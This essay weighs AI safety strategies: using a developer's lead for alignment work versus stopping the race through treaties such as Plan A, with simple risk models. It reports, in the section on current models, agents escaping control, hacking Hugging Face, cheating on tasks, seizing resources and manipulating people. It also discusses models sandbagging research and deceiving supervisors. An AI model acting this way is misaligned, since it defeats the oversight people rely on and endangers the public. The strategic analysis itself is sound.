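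In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) considers that strategy deeply flawed but gives a better list of advantages. CA23 grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 also says that Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways.

### Spending a six-month lead

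In Alexander's fallback plan, which combines all these ideas, safety-minded companies pull ahead, pause together just before reaching superintelligence, and use their lead to work on alignment. He calls the plan dangerous and says the companies would have to get many subtle points right. For example, a single company with a six-month lead might pause on 1 January, expecting its nearest rival to reach the same level on 1 July.

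The company has to recognise when it is on the brink of superintelligence and stop there. If it stops too early, its AI is too weak to help much, and the race resumes when the rival catches up on 1 July, while superintelligence is still some way off. If it stops too late, it may already have a system that it can't control.

In January, managers move staff and computing power from capabilities to alignment. They also have to decide how far to trust their AI as a researcher before they have solved alignment, and so before they know whether it is trustworthy. A misaligned system could produce subtly bad work or do less than its best.

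From February to May, the AI does most of the research. Ten thousand copies working at human speed would do about 3,300 years of work in these four months. Each copy would have to think 300 times as fast as a person to experience a full century. No human team could read the results, so the company would have to rely on other AI systems to check them. The company would probably make the most progress on questions where a right answer is easy to recognise, and in alignment it is often hard to recognise. In one small example, METR asked models for evaluations and got none that were useful.

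*Building the successor.* The company stopped short of superintelligence, so it has to use some of its lead to build one. Dario Amodei has proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 days before using a new model to train the next. With a six-month lead, the wait would last until the start of March and leave four months. Two companies with a joint lead of two months would have no time left. AdamYedidia (2026) explains in *Dwarkesh on public model release* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would go further and start the wait only when the public can use the model. Patel reasons that a company that doesn't trust a model enough to release it certainly shouldn't trust it to build its successor. This is a serious problem for a plan that uses an unreleased model for a job as dangerous as building a superintelligence.

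The rival might catch up before July. If the lead is six months of progress at the old pace, and AI has since doubled the rival's speed, as METR estimates it has doubled Anthropic's, the rival catches up at the start of April. A rival that steals the model catches up the same day. Even if everything goes to schedule, the final tests might show signs of deception on 20 June. The company could then release the system anyway, or hold it back while a less careful developer finishes its own.

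After release, an aligned superintelligence helps only if it can somehow protect the world from the unaligned one that would otherwise follow in July. CA23 describes this as a gamble on a "pivotal act", a single action that decisively changes the situation, such as preventing anyone else from building dangerous AI. A company that took such an action would hold extraordinary power, even if its system did exactly what it was told.

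Stopping a little early wastes part of a company's lead, but a company that trusts a deceptive system may not get another attempt. It should therefore probably err towards stopping early, though that leaves it with a weaker AI system to help it.

### How safe are current models?

Hubinger's good opinion of current models is only partly reassuring for the fallback plan. A model may do little harm simply because it isn't capable of much, and the plan relies on models just when those limits disappear. Alignment training and monitoring would then have to prevent harm.

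The events of summer 2026 don't inspire much confidence that a gradual takeoff will help or that companies will watch their most capable AIs closely. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book, recount that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and didn't start hacking other companies until July. Swarms of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. In a similar incident involving Anthropic, the AI manipulated people instead of hacking companies. According to Fortune, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. That makes a plan that depends on a company watching its most capable AI closely look worse. An optimist can still point out that everybody survived and that the warning changed some minds,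 which is roughly how a gradual takeoff is supposed to help.

Even rare cheating would be a problem at the scale of Alexander's plan. If a model cheated in one run in a hundred, it would cheat in about 100 of 10,000 alignment research runs, and someone would have to find them. A model that behaves honestly on small tasks may also have reasons to behave badly when the stakes are high.

### Short leads and unspent ones

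CA23 expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month. That is shorter than the low end of Greenblatt's range for Plan C, and it would barely get the company in the timeline above through January. Defenders of the strategy can partly answer this by pointing out that a lead grows as more companies join, because it is measured against the nearest developer outside the agreement. If the second and third companies both sign up, only the fourth one matters. A government could extend the lead further, as in Greenblatt's Plan B. But each new member also makes the agreement harder to reach and to check, and at some point it becomes the coordinated pause that the plan was supposed to do without.

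The rest of the strategy depends less on a long lead. Plan D hardly needs a lead, and researchers can develop audits or better monitoring years ahead and publish them for whichever company is in the lead by then. A one-month lead would be a reason to do as much of the work as possible beforehand.

Whether a company would give up its lead is a harder problem. It would have to stop selling better products just when they were most valuable, based on a judgement that the brink had come. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, notes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that conditional pauses require companies to act on ambiguous evidence about what others will do, and that companies don't tend to act on that kind of evidence. The same goes for ambiguous evidence about a model. Alexander accepts, in a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, that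 the safety-minded companies might fail to pause together.

He says the fallback needs more than a large lead and good alignment teams, and that people should be working now to make sure the companies will use their lead for safety. The most useful thing they could get is probably a rule that a company adopts early and that outsiders can check, because a promise to stop "when it becomes dangerous" leaves the decision to whoever has the most to lose by stopping. Amodei's waiting period is a modest example of such a rule, and Patel's version is easier to check because everyone can see when a model comes out.

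The last objection is that this approach speeds up the race. It clearly applies to the first step of Alexander's plan, in which the companies widen their lead, and Vitalik Buterin objects that the whole plan amounts to accelerating. It applies less to most safety research, although a method that makes AI more reliable also makes it easier to sell. Decker would reply that careless companies are racing anyway. This reply works only for a developer that follows the others, because one that leads gives its rivals something to copy.

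Suppose a careful company would reach the brink of superintelligence in 24 months and a careless rival in 30. If the company pushes harder, it gets there in 22 months, but the rival picks up some of its methods and arrives in 29. The company's lead has grown from six months to seven, but everyone else has lost a month. Alexander would call that a good trade if a month of alignment research with nearly superintelligent help is worth more than a month of whatever people could do today, including negotiating a treaty. If the rival copies everything, it arrives in 28 months, so the lead is still six months and the world has lost two months without any gain.

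## What is the case for stopping the race?

A longer lead helps little if nobody can make superintelligence safe in the time a race leaves. Some people who want to stop the race blame competition, because it pushes developers into risks they would otherwise avoid. Others think nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, so even a developer with no rivals would fail. The two groups campaign together but need different treaties. Slower development under joint supervision may be enough if competition is the problem, but if nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, development has to halt until somebody has learned much more, which could take decades.

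Both arguments depend on how much time safety work takes. Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that humanity loses if developers don't have enough time at each stage to make the next stage safe. AI can speed up alignment research, but it still takes time. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, complains that arguments about restraint sometimes don't address this point directly enough. If opponents of restraint admit that humanity needs a slowdown to survive in some realistic scenarios, he thinks they are in effect saying "our plan is to die" in those scenarios.

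### How competition cuts into safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of a race to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of disaster.

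Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on the model's enmity parameter. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose one team cuts its precautions slightly. It becomes a little more likely to win, which matters to it if it dislikes its rivals, but it also takes on extra risk in all the cases where it would have won anyway. The team keeps cutting until the gain no longer outweighs the loss. Its rivals do the same, so everyone is less safe without any team having improved its chance of winning.

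In the simplest version, no team knows its own skill or any other team's. Each team then chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, where μ is the highest possible skill, e is the enmity and n is the number of teams. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. With five teams, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it worries less about what would happen if it won.

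Knowledge makes things worse. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning. When everyone's skill is public, the strongest team takes just enough risk to stay in front, so it takes the most risk when its nearest rival is almost as skilled. But public knowledge of skill isn't always more dangerous than each team knowing only its own. With the enmity halved and μ set to 1, two teams have a 56% chance of disaster when each knows only its own skill, and a 42% chance when each also knows the other's.

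Adding teams nearly always increases the danger. The one narrow exception occurs when teams know only their own skill, because the weak teams then take all the risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. In that case, if μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge, share discoveries and build trust. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. In the bottom right corner of the table, for example, halving enmity cuts the risk from 67% to 45%.

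These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure a company's enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also assumes that teams know how much risk they are taking. Real companies may underestimate it, and the most optimistic company has the least reason to slow down, so the model could easily understate the danger of a race. It may also overstate the danger, since a company that causes a smaller accident can lose customers or face regulators before it builds anything catastrophic.

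The model also assumes that any team can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough, and this assumption matters more for the choice of treaty. It makes competition the whole problem, so an agreement that removes the pressure to cut corners would solve it.

### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They think this would happen even if the builder were careful, were American or had no competitors.

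Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how developers make AI systems, which they describe as grown rather than crafted. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read those numbers to find out what the system wants or whether it will want the same things later.

They then argue that training a system towards a target doesn't make it care about the target. Their main comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but it gave people a taste for sweetness rather than a desire for calories. People later made sucralose, which satisfies that taste with practically no calories. Nobody could easily have predicted sucralose by studying early humans. In the same way, an AI might behave helpfully in training and turn out to want something strange once it has the power to get it.

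A superintelligence with strange goals could come into conflict with people without hating them. It would have uses for energy and raw materials, and people would be in the way or might build a rival superintelligence. The book argues that humanity would lose such a conflict, though nobody can say exactly how, just as a person can expect to lose to a far stronger chess player without predicting the moves.

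The last part of the argument is that developers don't get a second try. They can test only systems too weak to take over, and then have to rely on those results for a system that could. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't repair once it has left, and also to running a nuclear reactor and defending a computer against hackers. Each of these is hard on its own, even with a good theory of how the system works.

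The evolutionary comparison is good evidence that training can produce goals that differ from its target. It is weaker evidence about how much they will differ, because developers can examine their results and start again, which evolution could not do. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that this helps only while developers can recognise a bad result. The step from somewhat wrong goals to everyone dying is also more disputable than the earlier steps, since an AI might care about people a little. But you don't have to share the book's near-certainty to want a treaty. Somebody who thinks the argument has a one-in-four chance of being right should still be willing to give up a lot to avoid testing it.

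### The treaty in the book

The book proposes that governments gather all the computing power capable of training or running more advanced AI in places that inspectors from several countries can monitor. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how much computing power is dangerous, so they suggest a low limit of around eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. Owning nine without monitoring would be illegal. The limit wouldn't affect phones and ordinary computers, but it would cover a single expensive server.

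They would also ban publishing research into more powerful or efficient AI methods, because a limit on chips gets weaker as methods improve. For example, if AI methods became twice as efficient every year, after ten years eight chips could do the work that takes about 8,000 today.

If a country outside the treaty built a large unmonitored data centre, the signatories would first use diplomacy. If that failed, they would have to be willing to destroy the data centre, by military force if necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this could lead to war, but they think superintelligence is the greater danger. They want the signatories to make this threat clear in advance so that nobody has to carry it out.

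The treaty has no date for resuming AI development. Its proponents suggest that the time might be used to make people more intelligent, in the hope that smarter people could solve alignment.

### What Plan A would do

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* shares the book's view of the race but proposes a plan that governments might find easier to accept. In its Plan A scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

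Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both are trying to cheat. *Introducing Plan A* explains how they would verify it. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, all in the two countries or in places closely tied to one of them. The companies would sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries would check that they did.

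The countries would also trace the chips that already exist. Most are in giant data centres, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces. The countries would find most of the rest through sales records. The forecasters estimate that this would locate 98.5% of the chips, which would then go to licensed sites that both countries could audit. Monitoring equipment would check what the chips were doing, though it would take one or two years to get ready.

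After the initial pause, companies could train stronger AI in the early 2030s, under a ceiling that both countries would raise at the same rate. The companies would pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI was roughly as capable as the greatest human geniuses, and have billions of copies work on alignment and other problems.

Because these AIs might not be trustworthy, the plan would keep them inside guarded data centres, with network connections so slow that stealing a model over them would take decades. Guards would search people for USB drives, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch for anything suspicious. The plan holds off on building superintelligence because nobody thinks these measures would contain it. Around 2040, if researchers were very sure that they had solved alignment, governments would give aligned AI the final say over a few critical matters, such as nuclear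 weapons, and superintelligence would follow.

The AI Futures Project wants research to be public so that governments and outsiders can see what is happening. It also wants dozens of companies to be able to catch up with the leaders, so that no single company or person controls the only superintelligences. A company would also have less reason to race towards a discovery it had to give away.

This is in some tension with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a race is more dangerous when the teams are close together and know it. Public research would put dozens of companies in that position. That shouldn't matter while the ceiling holds, because companies can't win by cutting back on safety if they aren't allowed to go further. But if the deal collapsed, the new race would have many more serious competitors than the old one.

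The timetable is a more immediate problem. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks that without a slowdown, superintelligence could well arrive by early 2028, a year before the deal in *AI 2040*. He concludes that in many futures where the leading company fails to solve alignment, avoiding catastrophe will require a pause or an aggressive slowdown in the next 6–12 months. Governments could hardly have the monitoring equipment ready by then. An agreement made that early would probably have to be cruder, since it is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a data centre is switched off than to find out what it is computing.

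Carlsmith distinguishes between "red-lighting", or halting progress, and "green-lighting", or approving further steps once they are safe. Red-lighting is easier to design because countries don't have to agree on what counts as safe or share sensitive algorithms to find out. He sees the appeal of halting first and working out the rest later, but warns that the rest may quickly become urgent if the halt isn't fully effective worldwide.

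### A slowdown or a long shutdown?

The AI Futures Project only slightly prefers the slowdown to a full pause, which it calls Plan S. One of the plan's creators told a critic in the project's discussion of the scenario that Plan S is a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". The comparison is also uneven because the project worked out Plan A year by year, with over a dozen supplements, while Plan S is a short sketch that deliberately trails off. Larsen (2026) acknowledges in *Plan A* that nobody has publicly worked out any of the rival proposals in nearly as much depth, so they may have unnoticed problems.

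The main argument against a long shutdown is that it won't last. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and that the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years. The forecasters put the chance that their own deal would dissolve or seriously weaken by 2040 at around 50%. If that failure rate stayed constant, an agreement starting in 2029 would have about a one-in-five chance of lasting 25 years and about a one-in-25 chance of lasting 50.

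The rate might change, because a treaty that survives its first ten years has inspectors, habits and supporters that a new one lacks. If agreements are fragile, the state of the world when they fail matters a lot. If Plan A collapsed in 2036, there would be far more chips than today and AI as capable as the best human researchers, so superintelligence might be months away. The world would also have several more years of alignment research, done with much better tools. If a shutdown collapsed in the same year, developers would restart from roughly where they had stopped. A shutdown in which governments also dismantled the chip factories could set them back much further.

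Supporters of the long shutdown therefore have to say what they would do with the time. One answer, from a commenter in the same discussion, is to make people smarter. The commenter argued that humanity may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, and that people should want better judgement before making an irreversible decision. The commenter had in mind raising the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations, or about 45 IQ points. Plan A's defender thought this almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60, and worried that enhanced people might just build superintelligence faster.

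A few exceptional alignment researchers might be enough, and society could produce them sooner than it could change everyone. But a child born in 2030 wouldn't be doing research until the 2050s, so enhancing embryos makes sense only if the shutdown lasts at least 25 years. Plan A's supporters doubt it can last that long.

Plan A relies on AI researchers instead, which is hard to accept if you think people can't keep control of billions of artificial geniuses. When *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* urged the American government to implement the plan's recommendations, a commenter objected that handing over to AI in "barely over a decade" would be "indescribably abhorrent". The commenter added that recent political momentum favours the shutdown. Politicians may also find a halt easier to explain than a capability ceiling that rises on a schedule. Mowshowitz agrees that going slower would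 be better if it were possible, but thinks the question is what people can achieve.

### Secret projects and better algorithms

In *AI 2040*, a country that cheats as much as possible hides 1.5% of its chips and uses them to build military AI. If it had ten million advanced chips, the secret project would have 150,000. *AI 2040* calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. It puts the chance that a secret project will, before 2040, build AI that beats top experts at virtually everything at about 10%, much lower than the chance that the deal collapses openly.

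Secret projects are a bigger problem for a shutdown than for Plan A. Under Plan A, legal AI improves until the mid-2030s, so a cheater's smaller system is usually behind and gives the cheater little power over anyone. Under a shutdown, legal AI stops improving, so a hidden project that improves slowly for 15 years could end up with the most capable AI in the world. Supporters of a shutdown can answer that the cheater would have to keep the project secret all that time, while its equipment wore out and was hard to replace.

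Algorithms are harder to control than chips. Carlsmith points out that as algorithms improve, any chips that escaped the agreement become more dangerous. Under Plan A, most progress is meant to come from extra computing power rather than better algorithms, but researchers remain free to publish. One critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion considers this freedom a fatal mistake, because somebody might publish a method that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware. The critic would allow only researchers with security clearances to work with advanced methods, and notes that the American government has kept some radar and nuclear research secret for decades.

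The reply was that such a rule would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and that restricting speech is usually bad. Another participant objected that if officials from both countries supervised the secret research, both governments would learn about a dangerous algorithm, and each could run it on hidden chips without telling the other. The deal would then survive only if both governments were frightened enough not to run the algorithm, even when they thought the other might. The critic accepted that this would still be very bad news, and valued secrecy mainly for the delay.

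Another participant in the discussion would reverse Plan A's priorities by strictly limiting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. They thought this might gain 15–30 years in many cases. A limit on chips has the practical advantage that inspectors can count them, though it would have to keep falling as algorithms improved.

A halt can probably rely on tracing chips for a decade or two, but after that it would need something much more intrusive. As chips improve, a university might eventually be able to train a model that now takes a data centre the size of a city. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that preventing this completely could take authoritarian measures or a general slowdown of the economy.

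### Who would have the power?

Carlsmith worries most that international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development, and that democracies would unwisely give up ground to authoritarian countries. He sees a conflict between two kinds of safety. An agreement that lets research continue and approves new systems needs more institutions with access to the most advanced AI than a plain halt does, and those institutions could become very powerful.

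The race would also concentrate power. The AI Futures Project expects that if a company aligned superintelligence during a race, a tiny group of people, or one person, would effectively control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Some of their options would amount to taking over the world. Data centre inspections to enforce a stop look fairly mild by comparison. This argument is weaker if you expect AI to progress slowly, because the race might then not produce such a dominant winner.

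Plan A does more to limit companies than governments. Two governments would decide how capable AI may become, while other countries would get shared benefits and a role as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". China may accept partly because it is behind and would benefit from a tie. An American who thinks a world shaped by the Chinese government would be almost as bad as extinction would see that as a reason to refuse. Someone who thinks a misaligned AI is the most likely winner of a race gives up much less by accepting a tie.

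Mowshowitz warns against treating every costly measure as authoritarian. That is reasonable, since governments already inspect nuclear plants and license drugs without becoming dictatorships. But the book's treaty would make it a crime to own more than a certain number of chips or to publish certain research, and neither rule has an end date. A government could misuse those powers, and the longer they lasted, the more they would depend on officials who weren't there when the treaty was made.

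### Would development ever restart?

Some people fear that a pause would slow AI too much. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting even a moderate risk of extinction, and reverses the title of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to "if no one builds it, everyone dies". On this account, AI is advancing because chips get cheaper and investors keep putting in more money. Investment depends on momentum and market mood, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long collapse in funding, leaving only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress.

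This is mainly an argument against a full shutdown. Under Plan A, companies would train better systems from the early to the mid-2030s and could still sell AI during the pause that followed, so investors would still have a reason to fund them. AI research has also recovered from long funding collapses before, when it had far fewer useful products. But wolajacy's worry has some basis. Governments rarely abolish inspectorates, and a technology can stay unpopular in some countries for decades after an accident, as nuclear power has.

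Katja Grace, whose 2022 essay made the early case for slowing AI, had already answered most of the worry that AI development, once stopped, would never restart. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she says the idea of never restarting "feels kind of crazy", though she allows that she may be missing something. She argues that if superintelligence is as wonderful as its supporters think, people are unlikely to forget about it. She compares those who fear a permanent stop to someone on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. She also objects to the assumption that people today must decide because later generations won't.

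The fear that AI development would never restart is also in tension with the fear that nobody can enforce a halt. If chips keep getting cheaper, as wolajacy expects, building superintelligence gets easier every year, and a permanent ban takes more and more effort to maintain. A halt could still collapse early or last forever, but whatever makes it difficult to enforce should also make it easier to end.

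Grace thinks it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping it too much, because the possible harm from too little regulation is much greater. She adds that bad rules very often just slow things down by accident, which she doesn't consider much of a problem. She is less convincing on this point, because Carlsmith lists mistakes that could make the world less safe, such as a clumsy measure that turns the public against regulation, or a pause that lets chips and research accumulate until progress resumes in a dangerous rush. Grace's argument is a good answer to people who would delay a halt until they had perfect rules, but it is less useful for choosing between one halt and another.

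She also disagrees with people who treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that it would be dangerous to wake. Both designs for a halt need a lot of public support, so anyone who wants one must eventually take that risk.

The importance of the risk of never restarting depends on how dangerous it is to continue. Suppose wolajacy is right that a world without superintelligence is as bad as extinction. If building it now carries a 50% risk of extinction and a pause would cut that to 25%, the pause is better as long as the chance of never restarting is below one in three. If the risk now is 10% and a pause would cut it to 5%, the chance of never restarting has to be below about 5%. Someone who puts the current risk at 50% could therefore think Grace is much too confident about restarting and still want the pause, but at 10% the case for pausing depends on Grace being right.

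## Is it coherent to support both strategies?

People who can't tell whether the risk of continuing is nearer 10% or 50%, and who doubt that a treaty will arrive in time, often say they support both strategies. The simplest version comes from a commenter on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, who complained that Tegmark had overlooked the option of seeking global coordination while preparing for a rush, without asking a responsible developer to stop alone. Another commenter summarised a poll on the forum LessWrong, where about 30 voters gave the most support to pausing AI if the whole world does it and almost none to pausing unilaterally. Thirty self-selected voters can't represent a whole community, but others clearly share the first commenter's view.

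Some critics think that people who say they support both strategies don't mean it. The critics may be right about some people, but an insincere person can still recommend a coherent plan, so the plan's coherence has to be judged separately.

### Beliefs, statements, work and portfolios

Supporting a strategy can mean believing in it, saying so in public, or working on it. A field can also support both strategies by dividing its people and money between them.

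The two strategies are easiest to combine as beliefs. Someone can consistently think that a halt would be best, that it probably won't happen, and that safety work would help if it doesn't. But campaigning for a halt makes no sense for someone who thinks that no amount of effort can make one more likely. Someone who thinks a halt would turn out worse than a race has a reason to campaign against it.

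Public statements are trickier because they affect what other people do. The AI Futures Project recommends its Plan A although its forecasters give that plan, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. They accept that choosing the lesser evil is generally right, but they don't want to advocate one so likely to end in extinction or dictatorship, and they think a good plan can happen if enough people ask for it. Recommending an unlikely plan isn't contradictory, but it is much odder to tell a government that superintelligence is inevitable and then ask it for a treaty, because a government that believes the forecast will see no point in the treaty.

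Some people support a halt but don't say so publicly. Tegmark reports that someone at a leading company would have signed the 2025 superintelligence statement but feared for their career. He invited nervous employees to promise to sign if five or ten colleagues, or any number they chose, also signed. Like a conditional pause, this lets people commit without having to act alone.

The strategies compete most directly for people's working time. Some jobs also work against each other, since a person trying to lengthen a careful company's lead needs that company to go faster, while a person campaigning for a halt needs it to accept a limit. But one person can work on each strategy at different times. One commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* planned to "try our best on both axes and hope it's enough", and was mostly working on international coordination at the time. The commenter expected to return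 to technical questions after doing the obvious things to alert the world.

A field can support both strategies even if no member supports both. If half its members are campaigners who think alignment is hopeless and the other half are alignment researchers who think treaties are hopeless, the field as a whole is still hedged.

### A small model

A simple calculation helps to show when the two kinds of work are worth doing. The numbers are invented, and the model is only an illustration. Let s be the chance that somebody stops the race, a the chance of a good outcome if they do, and q the chance of a good outcome if they don't. The overall chance of a good outcome is then

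V = s·a + (1 − s)·q.

Suppose the race has a 10% chance of stopping (s = 0.10), and the chance of a good outcome is 0.8 if it stops (a) and 0.3 if it continues (q). The overall chance of a good outcome, V, is then 0.08 + 0.27 = 0.35. Raising s by one percentage point adds 0.005 to V, because it moves 1% of possible futures from a 0.3 chance of a good outcome to a 0.8 chance. Raising q by one point adds 0.009, because it helps in the 90% of futures where the race continues. With these numbers, campaigning to stop the race is the better use of effort only if the same effort would raise s more than 1.8 times as much as it would raise q.

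A pessimist about alignment might put q at 0.05 instead.

| | q = 0.3 | q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall chance of a good outcome (V) | 0.35 | 0.125 |
| Gain from one more point of s | 0.005 | 0.0075 |
| Gain from one more point of q | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| How much further effort must move s | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |

Even for the pessimist, a point of q is worth slightly more than a point of s, because the race will probably continue. But pessimists usually also think that q is very hard to raise, and the model doesn't account for that difficulty. If ten more researchers would raise q by a hundredth of a point and ten more campaigners would raise s by a tenth, adding the campaigners would help much more in both columns. Most of the disagreement is about how much effort can change each number.

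As Ruth's figures for a treaty showed, safety work for a race matters less when a halt is more likely. A point of s becomes worth more than a point of q once s passes 0.25 in the pessimist's case and 0.5 in the other, so early success in campaigning is a reason to do more of it.

Figures from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project nearly fit the model. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A, and considers loss of control more likely than not if the race continues. So a is about 0.85 and q is below 0.5. For s between 5% and 20%, effort has to move s 1.8 to 2.1 times as far as q if q is 0.4, and 1.1 to 1.3 times as far if q is 0.1. The much-debated question of whether a treaty is realistic hardly affects the comparison within this range, while the danger of the race affects it more.

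Preparing for a halt can also be worthwhile when s is low. In the AI Futures Project's discussion of its scenario, a critic argued for putting most effort into unlikely futures in which humanity gets lucky, for example because political will to slow AI suddenly appears. Governments would then need a workable plan immediately. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the will appears, and governments that have it manage a working halt half the time, which gives the model's s of 0.10. If better preparation let them succeed three quarters of the time, s would rise to 0.15 without anyone becoming more willing to stop. This would help as much as raising q by nearly three percentage points.

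### When one strategy harms the other

The analysis so far has assumed, too generously, that work on one strategy does not affect the other. With q at 0.3, safety work that raises q by one point does net harm if it lowers s by more than 1.8 points, and campaigning that raises s by one point does net harm if it lowers q by more than about 0.56 points. For the pessimist, these limits are 1.2 and 0.83 points. Pessimists therefore have more reason than someone who puts q at 0.3 to worry about safety work that makes a halt less likely, and less reason to worry about campaigns that make a race more dangerous.

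Safety work could lower s by preventing the accidents that would frighten people into stopping. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, illustrates this with the Crucial Scenario. In 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to stop development. In 2040 a company releases a more powerful system that gets past the old technology and destroys humanity.

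Suppose there is a 10% chance of an accident like the one in 2030, and a 30% chance that it would lead to a lasting halt. A method that reliably prevents the accident lowers s by three points, to 0.07. If the same method raises q by two points, the overall chance of a good outcome rises slightly when q started at 0.3, from 0.350 to 0.354. When q started at 0.05, it falls from 0.125 to 0.121. So two people could agree about everything the method does and still disagree about whether to develop it. (Neither figure counts the people in the city.)

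Cappelen and his co-authors recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to raise the chance that an accident or near-accident leads to a ban. They think an accident is more likely to lead to one if an AI system clearly caused it and developers couldn't easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. They don't conclude that anyone should let accidents happen. A given accident may do little to bring about a ban, and preventing it avoids harm.

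The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents met the first of these conditions but probably not the second, since a company can describe an escape from a test environment as a fault in the environment and repair it. The race continued, which suggests that preventing small accidents does little to reduce the chance of a halt. A developer that catches a dangerous system in time and publishes what happened might even raise s, because near-accidents can frighten people too.

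Cappelen and colleagues say that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer rules that hold companies responsible after an accident over rules that require a licence before release, because licences prevent more of the accidents the strategy relies on. Tegmark wants to stop the race, yet he supports licences. He is probably right, because a strict enough licence requirement would itself stop the release of unsafe superintelligence, without waiting for an accident.

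Wei Dai makes a related argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Some safety problems are legible, so company leaders and policymakers can understand them and will probably hold a system back until they are solved. Others are illegible because they are obscure or most people have a blind spot about them. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait and leaves less time for the illegible ones. On this view, some safety work has low or even negative value, and making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. A researcher who makes a problem legible should then consider moving on to another.

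If Wei Dai is right, solving a visible problem could lower q as well as s, since developers would start using dangerous systems sooner and with more hidden faults. But the argument assumes that leaders stop when they see a problem, and one commenter doubted that they do. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Wei Dai also discusses a reply, based on Paul Christiano's views, that researchers may need to solve the visible problems before they can make progress on the hidden ones.

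The commenter's objection seems good for now, because companies keep releasing systems with well-known faults. It would weaken if governments began to license AI systems, because a visible fault would then delay a release and fixing it would end the delay. So campaigners who win binding safety standards will also make Wei Dai's worry more realistic.

Campaigns can damage safety work too. Scott Alexander feared that a fight with the companies would turn AI researchers against safety, and a campaign could also persuade the most worried employees to leave the most careful company. Such effects don't have to be large to outweigh the gain in s, since the limit in the first case is only about half a point of q for every point of s. The commenter who didn't want a responsible developer to stop alone was in effect claiming that the loss in q would outweigh any gain in s.

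Another commenter under Tegmark's post described the basic disagreement as a trade-off. One group thinks alignment research is worth doing even though it might provide cover for racing, and the other thinks the cover problem is too severe. In the model, they disagree about whether safety work lowers s by more than 1.8 points for each point it adds to q. Nobody has measured this ratio, and it surely differs between a method that makes a commercial product more reliable and a published demonstration that models deceive their supervisors.

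The demonstration might well raise both numbers, and regulation at home might do the same. Kokotajlo now wishes that *AI 2040* had shown the United States regulating its own companies before it approached China. The rules would make the race a bit safer even if talks failed, and China would be more likely to take the offer seriously if the United States had already accepted some of the burden. He admits that the rules would also help China catch up slightly.

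### Why divide the effort?

People often call the combined position a hedge, but the usual reason for hedging investments doesn't apply to V. An investor who owns shares in both an umbrella company and an ice cream company gives up some possible profit so that bad weather can't ruin them, which makes sense because losing your last thousand dollars hurts more than gaining another thousand helps. V is already the chance of the outcome that everyone wants, so there is no similar reason to accept a lower V. If putting all the effort into one strategy gave a 40% chance of a good outcome and dividing it gave 38%, dividing it would just make a good outcome less likely.

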